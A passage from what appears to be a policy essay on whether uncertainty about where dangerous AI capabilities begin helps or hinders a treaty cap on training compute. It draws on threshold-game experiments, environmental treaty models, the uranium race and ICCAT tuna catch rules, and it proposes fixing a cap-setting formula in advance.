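| Threshold, in chips | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged | What another €1 chip returns to its buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% | €15.05 if it completes the total |
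| 145–155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% | €1.55 |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% | €0.80 |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% | €0.55 |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% | €0.20 |

In the 145–155 version, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 version, no group had a chance, because none reached 140. The midpoint was 150 in every version, so the students were responding to the width of the range, not its centre.

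The collapse follows from what a chip is worth to the student who pays for it. When the threshold is known and the other nine have given 135 chips, a student who withholds the last 15 saves €5.25 and loses €15. Every contribution is decisive. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip inside that range reduces the chance of the loss by only 1/R. Its buyer gets back 15/R + 0.05 euros for the euro it costs, so buying pays only if

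R ≤ 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg call this the dividing line. A range of 10 chips falls inside it and a range of 20 falls outside. Each chip is worth ten times as much to the group as to one student, or €8 when the range is 20 chips wide, so the students were passing up contributions well worth making for the group because each hoped somebody else would pay. Groups facing the widest range still pledged 158 chips on average, but delivered 77.

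The theory behind the experiments comes from Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. According to the paper, when countries know where the threshold is, the threat of catastrophe enforces the agreement, because a country that cheats would bring the catastrophe on itself. Under wide uncertainty, cheating only makes the catastrophe slightly more likely, and most of the added harm falls on other countries.

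A single-round game is a harsh test because players have no chance to learn. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 a round into a common account. If the account ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90% of whatever they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that knew only the range learned without warning that it had narrowed.

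| What players knew | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

Uncertainty did less damage here than in the one-round game, partly because the range started at zero, so even a small contribution added some safety. The narrowest range clearly raised contributions. The improvement from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each version.

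The groups that received the narrow range could have made themselves completely safe with a total of $132, or $22 each, but only two of the ten did so. The rest aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which saved $2 each but left an even chance of disaster. Negotiators who set a cap at the median of a panel's curve would be making the same mistake.

### What a compute cap changes

If the experimental results apply directly to AI, a shared estimate is unlikely to make a cap easier to agree. The students cooperated when they knew the threshold to within about 3%, but not when they knew it only to within 7%. Climate Central reports Barrett's view that uncertainty about a climate threshold would have to fall to near zero to change countries' incentives, and that it never will. In the example distribution, the top of the "likely" range is 730 times the bottom. It would still be 45 times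 the bottom in the optimistic case of three independent lines of evidence.

But the dividing line depends on the ratio of the stakes, so 3% has no special meaning outside the laboratory. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have moved to 158 chips, and even the widest range would have fallen inside it. A government that believes loss of control would mean extinction might therefore find restraint worthwhile even if the estimate of where danger begins were very uncertain, while one that expects a month of serious cyberattacks would not. Agreeing on how bad the danger is could help governments agree on a cap as much as agreeing on where it begins.

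The number of players matters too, because when only a few are decisive, none can assume that its own conduct hardly counts. Each student bore a tenth of the group's loss, while the United States and China together hold about nine-tenths of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers. If two players shared the same total loss and the same total benefit from each chip, each would stand to lose €75, and the dividing line would move from 15.8 chips to 100, just enough to cover the widest range in the experiment.

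Other differences make a cap harder. The students' chips were added together, so one student could make up for another's shortfall. A cap depends on the largest single training run, so restraint in one country cannot offset a run of 10^28 FLOP in another. The students could also gain only a few euros by free-riding, whereas a state that breaks a cap while others keep it gets a more capable model than anyone else has.

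Suppose the cap is 10^25.5 FLOP and a state secretly trains a model with 10^26.5. On the example distribution, this raises the chance that somebody's model has the dangerous capability from 5% to 16%. If the state estimates that it would lose L if the capability existed, its expected loss from the breach is about 0.11L. It benefits from the breach whenever its private gain exceeds that amount, and it can ignore the harm to everyone else. If everybody instead knew that onset was exactly 10^28 FLOP, they could set the cap just below that, and a state that broke it would lose the full L.

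If the state suspects that its rival has already trained a model with 10^26.5 FLOP, it can expect a training run of its own at that size to restore parity while hardly changing the chance that the capability exists somewhere. Each state's reason to comply therefore depends on its confidence that the other is complying. Inspectors can provide that confidence, unlike a panel of scientists.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the natural consequences of an action are too uncertain to deter countries, countries have to add penalties of their own. They cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries outside it. Parties to a compute cap could refuse to sell chips to a violator, though that would work much better against a country that imports its chips than against the United States.

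The comparison has a deeper problem. None of the students wanted to cross the threshold, whereas a dangerous capability may be an asset to the state that controls it. If a panel announced that models trained with 10^27 FLOP or more could disable foreign power grids, some governments would take the figure as a warning, while others would use it to plan how much compute they needed.

Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that estimates in 1939–40 of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, a roughly 90,000-fold spread that is about the same as the 90% range of the example distribution. At that time, scientists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed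 enough for the Americans to forecast accurately when they would have a bomb, and spending rose sharply. The war and the fear of a German bomb would have increased spending anyway, but the better threshold estimate helped to start a race. The uranium case may be the closer model for cyberattack and weapons, while the students' game is closer for loss of control, which no government wants.

### The veil of uncertainty

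Some economists and political scientists think negotiators can find it easier to agree on a rule when they don't know how it will affect them. The argument goes back to Brennan and Buchanan's 1985 book on constitutional rules. It holds that people in this position tend to choose a rule they could tolerate wherever they ended up. The political scientist Oran Young applied this idea, known as the "veil of uncertainty", to environmental treaties in 1994.

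Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, models the idea with two countries that can each cut pollution. Both benefit from the total cut, but by amounts they do not yet know. Kolstad measures how hard it is to reach an agreement by the size of the side-payment needed to keep either country from losing by it.

For example, let each country's benefit per unit of total cuts be somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and let a cut of q units cost q²/2. While neither country knows its benefit, each expects 0.5. If each acted alone, it would cut 0.5 units and expect a payoff of 0.375. The best joint plan is for each to cut one unit, which raises the expected payoff to 0.5, so both sign without any payment between them. Now suppose they learn that one country's benefit is 0.2 and the other's is 0.8. The best joint plan is the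 same, but the first country would get −0.10 under it, compared with 0.18 if each acted alone. It will refuse unless the other pays it at least 0.28.

Kolstad also cites the economist Richard Cooper, who studied a century of public health agreements and concluded the opposite, that countries seldom cooperate systematically while the benefits are uncertain. The two views are easier to reconcile if we ask what the countries are uncertain about.

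Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, modelled countries that decide whether to join a treaty and then how much to cut emissions. Na and Shin had earlier found that three countries would all join if they had to decide before learning who would benefit most, but not afterwards. With four or more countries, Finus and Pintassilgo found that three join before learning this and only two join after. But when every country will gain the same amount and only the size of that gain is uncertain, three join either way, and knowing the size makes them better off because they can cut by the right amount.

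If members can compensate one another by sharing the gains, knowing who benefits no longer reduces the treaty's membership, and with nine or more countries, it can even increase membership. Countries that differ greatly have more to gain from a deal, provided the winners pay the losers.

For a compute cap, the problem is that one number carries both kinds of information. A panel that estimates onset tells governments how much restraint everyone needs, which they should want to know, but it also tells them which states a cap would keep behind others. In the earlier example of a leading and a trailing state, a shift of about one and a half orders of magnitude in the panel's median determined whether the treaty kept the trailing state behind or let it catch up. Finus and Pintassilgo's result suggests publishing the estimate anyway and compensating the states it hurts, perhaps with access to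 the leader's models, though the leader might not offer that.

Whether it is safe to publish what rivals can do is a separate question. In the most relevant model, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each divides its effort between speed and safety, the winner uses the technology, and any disaster harms both. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both.

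The risk is never higher when states know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than when each knows only its own. A state that cannot tell whether it is ahead has little reason to think that cutting corners on safety will win it the race. Making every state's capability public can lower or raise the risk, because states cut fewer corners when they discover they are far apart and more when they discover they are nearly level. On balance, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

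In the extreme case, where the slightest lead decides the race, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by a measure of how much it minds losing, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.09 and that measure is 0.9, the leader accepts a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.9 or more, it takes no risk.

This model does not include a treaty, and the estimate of onset is not itself information about a rival. But a panel would need each developer's test results and training compute to make the estimate, and publishing those would show everyone how close the race was. If AI systems soon take over AI research, a lead of a few months may matter a great deal, and AI would then be the decisive kind of race in which openness increases the danger. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing the pooled curve and keeping company-level data confidential, though it would lose some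 credibility with governments that want to check its work. This still looks better than leaving every state to test its own AI systems in secret, which is never safer than ignorance in the model.

### Fixing the rule before the number

Governments could agree before the panel reports that the cap will be the 5% point of its distribution, whatever that turns out to be, rather than bargain over a cap afterwards. They would then be arguing about how much risk to tolerate, without knowing for certain whom their choice would favour.

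Atlantic fishing nations have adopted a rule of this kind through the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which sets catch limits for bluefin tuna. In a draft of the rule, ICCAT (2022) recalled that it had often had difficulty setting limits based on its scientists' advice. NOAA Fisheries (2023) describes the rule, adopted in 2022, as a framework agreed in advance for setting limits. Scientists enter new data, and the procedure calculates the allowable catch. Under the final text (ICCAT, 2022), the commission must adopt limits based on that calculation unless its scientific committee finds exceptional circumstances.

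The governments express their preferences through the procedure's settings. CCSBT (2023), a report from the sister body for southern bluefin tuna, lists its settings: a 60% chance that the stock is in good condition, and limits that last three years and can rise by no more than 20% or fall by no more than 35% from one period to the next. A similar procedure for albacore has since produced a 25% increase in the limit, which the commission adopted, according to NOAA Fisheries.

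Tuna is a gentler case, since a limit that is slightly wrong costs some fish and scientists can count the stock again. The same arithmetic would work for compute, though. With a normal curve, the cap at the 5% point is

cap = 10^(median exponent − 1.64 × standard deviation)

| Panel's median | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.5 | 10^25.5 FLOP |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 | 10^24.5 FLOP |
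| 10^29 FLOP | 1.5 | 10^26.5 FLOP |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.0 | 10^26.4 FLOP |
| 10^28 FLOP | 2.0 | 10^24.7 FLOP |

On the example distribution, the cap of 10^25.5 FLOP lies almost exactly halfway, in orders of magnitude, between the caps that the 1% and 17% governments want. Under the rule, they would have to negotiate that compromise only once, whereas every new estimate would otherwise reopen the whole dispute, including the part about risk that no evidence can settle.

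Under the rule, a more precise estimate can also raise the cap. If new research narrowed the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.0 without moving the median, the cap would rise almost sevenfold. A state that wanted to train larger models would therefore have a reason to open its laboratories to the panel, if it expected reassuring results.

Governments that agree to a formula before the estimate arrives can still partly predict whom it will favor. They can ask the same experts the panel will ask, and a leading state knows that it leads. In the example of the two rivals, the trailing state could train a larger model than it already has only if the panel's median came out above about 10^28.5 FLOP, and its own scientists could give it a fair idea of how likely that is. When the estimate arrives, the state that loses out can still try to renegotiate. A legislature may also be reluctant to ratify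 a formula without knowing what it will require.

Fixing the number first avoids that last difficulty, because each government knows how a cap of 10^25 FLOP would affect its own companies and has nothing to gain at the outset by pressuring a panel. The difficulties come at the first revision, when governments have to bargain again under whatever revision clause the treaty contains.

### Taking the profit out of shading

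The main drawback of the rule is that the panel's estimate determines the cap. If the estimate is only one argument among many, a government that pushes it up may achieve little. Suppose that in ordinary bargaining the cap moves by a third of an order of magnitude for every order of magnitude the estimate moves. Overstating the median tenfold then raises the cap by a factor of about 2.2, whereas under the rule it raises the cap tenfold. A government can also raise the cap by persuading the panel to claim more precision, as the table shows, and this attracts less attention than disputing the median.

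Limiting how much the cap can change each year reduces what a government gains by exaggerating. If the cap can at most double in a year, a tenfold exaggeration only doubles it in the first year, and the government would have to sustain the exaggeration for more than three years to get the full increase. The limit only delays the gain, but sustaining an exaggeration as new test results arrive is harder than making one.

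A cap needs much more room to fall than to rise. With algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, it has to fall to a twenty-seventh of its starting value in three years to hold the risk steady. The tuna settings would allow a cut of only 35%, which would leave a cap that began at a 5% risk carrying a risk of about 21%. So the treaty might allow the cap to double or fall to a tenth of its value in a year, with larger emergency cuts if evaluators found a dangerous capability below it. States would still have a reason to understate onset, such as halting a rival's progress. That could make the cap needlessly strict, but a cap that is too strict is less dangerous than one that is too loose, and later estimates could slowly raise it.

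The panel could also take the median of its members' own 5% points, which no single member can pull up by exaggerating. To move the estimate, a government would then have to win over members near the middle of the panel, and a limit on yearly changes would slow any shift it achieved.

Limits on how far the cap can change don't constrain the first estimate, because there is no earlier cap to compare it with. Shading the estimate would therefore bring the most benefit at that point. Governments could prevent this by writing a starting number into the treaty and using the rule only to move it. If the cap started at 10^25 FLOP and a panel's estimate was 10^25.5, the cap could double in the first year and reach the estimate in the second. Governments would be able to see whom the starting number favours, which loses some of the advantage of agreeing to a rule before knowing its result. That seems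 acceptable, because a panel's first estimate deserves the least trust.

The treaty would also have to specify what happens if no estimate arrives. NOAA Fisheries reports that ICCAT nearly adopted a procedure for North Atlantic swordfish in 2023 but had to postpone it because the scientific advice was late. If a late report left the compute cap unchanged, the risk would grow as algorithms improved, and governments that wanted a looser cap would gain by delaying the panel. Cutting the cap by default to a third of its previous level each year would remove that advantage. It would also give the states that most want to build advanced AI a strong reason to want the panel to finish on time.
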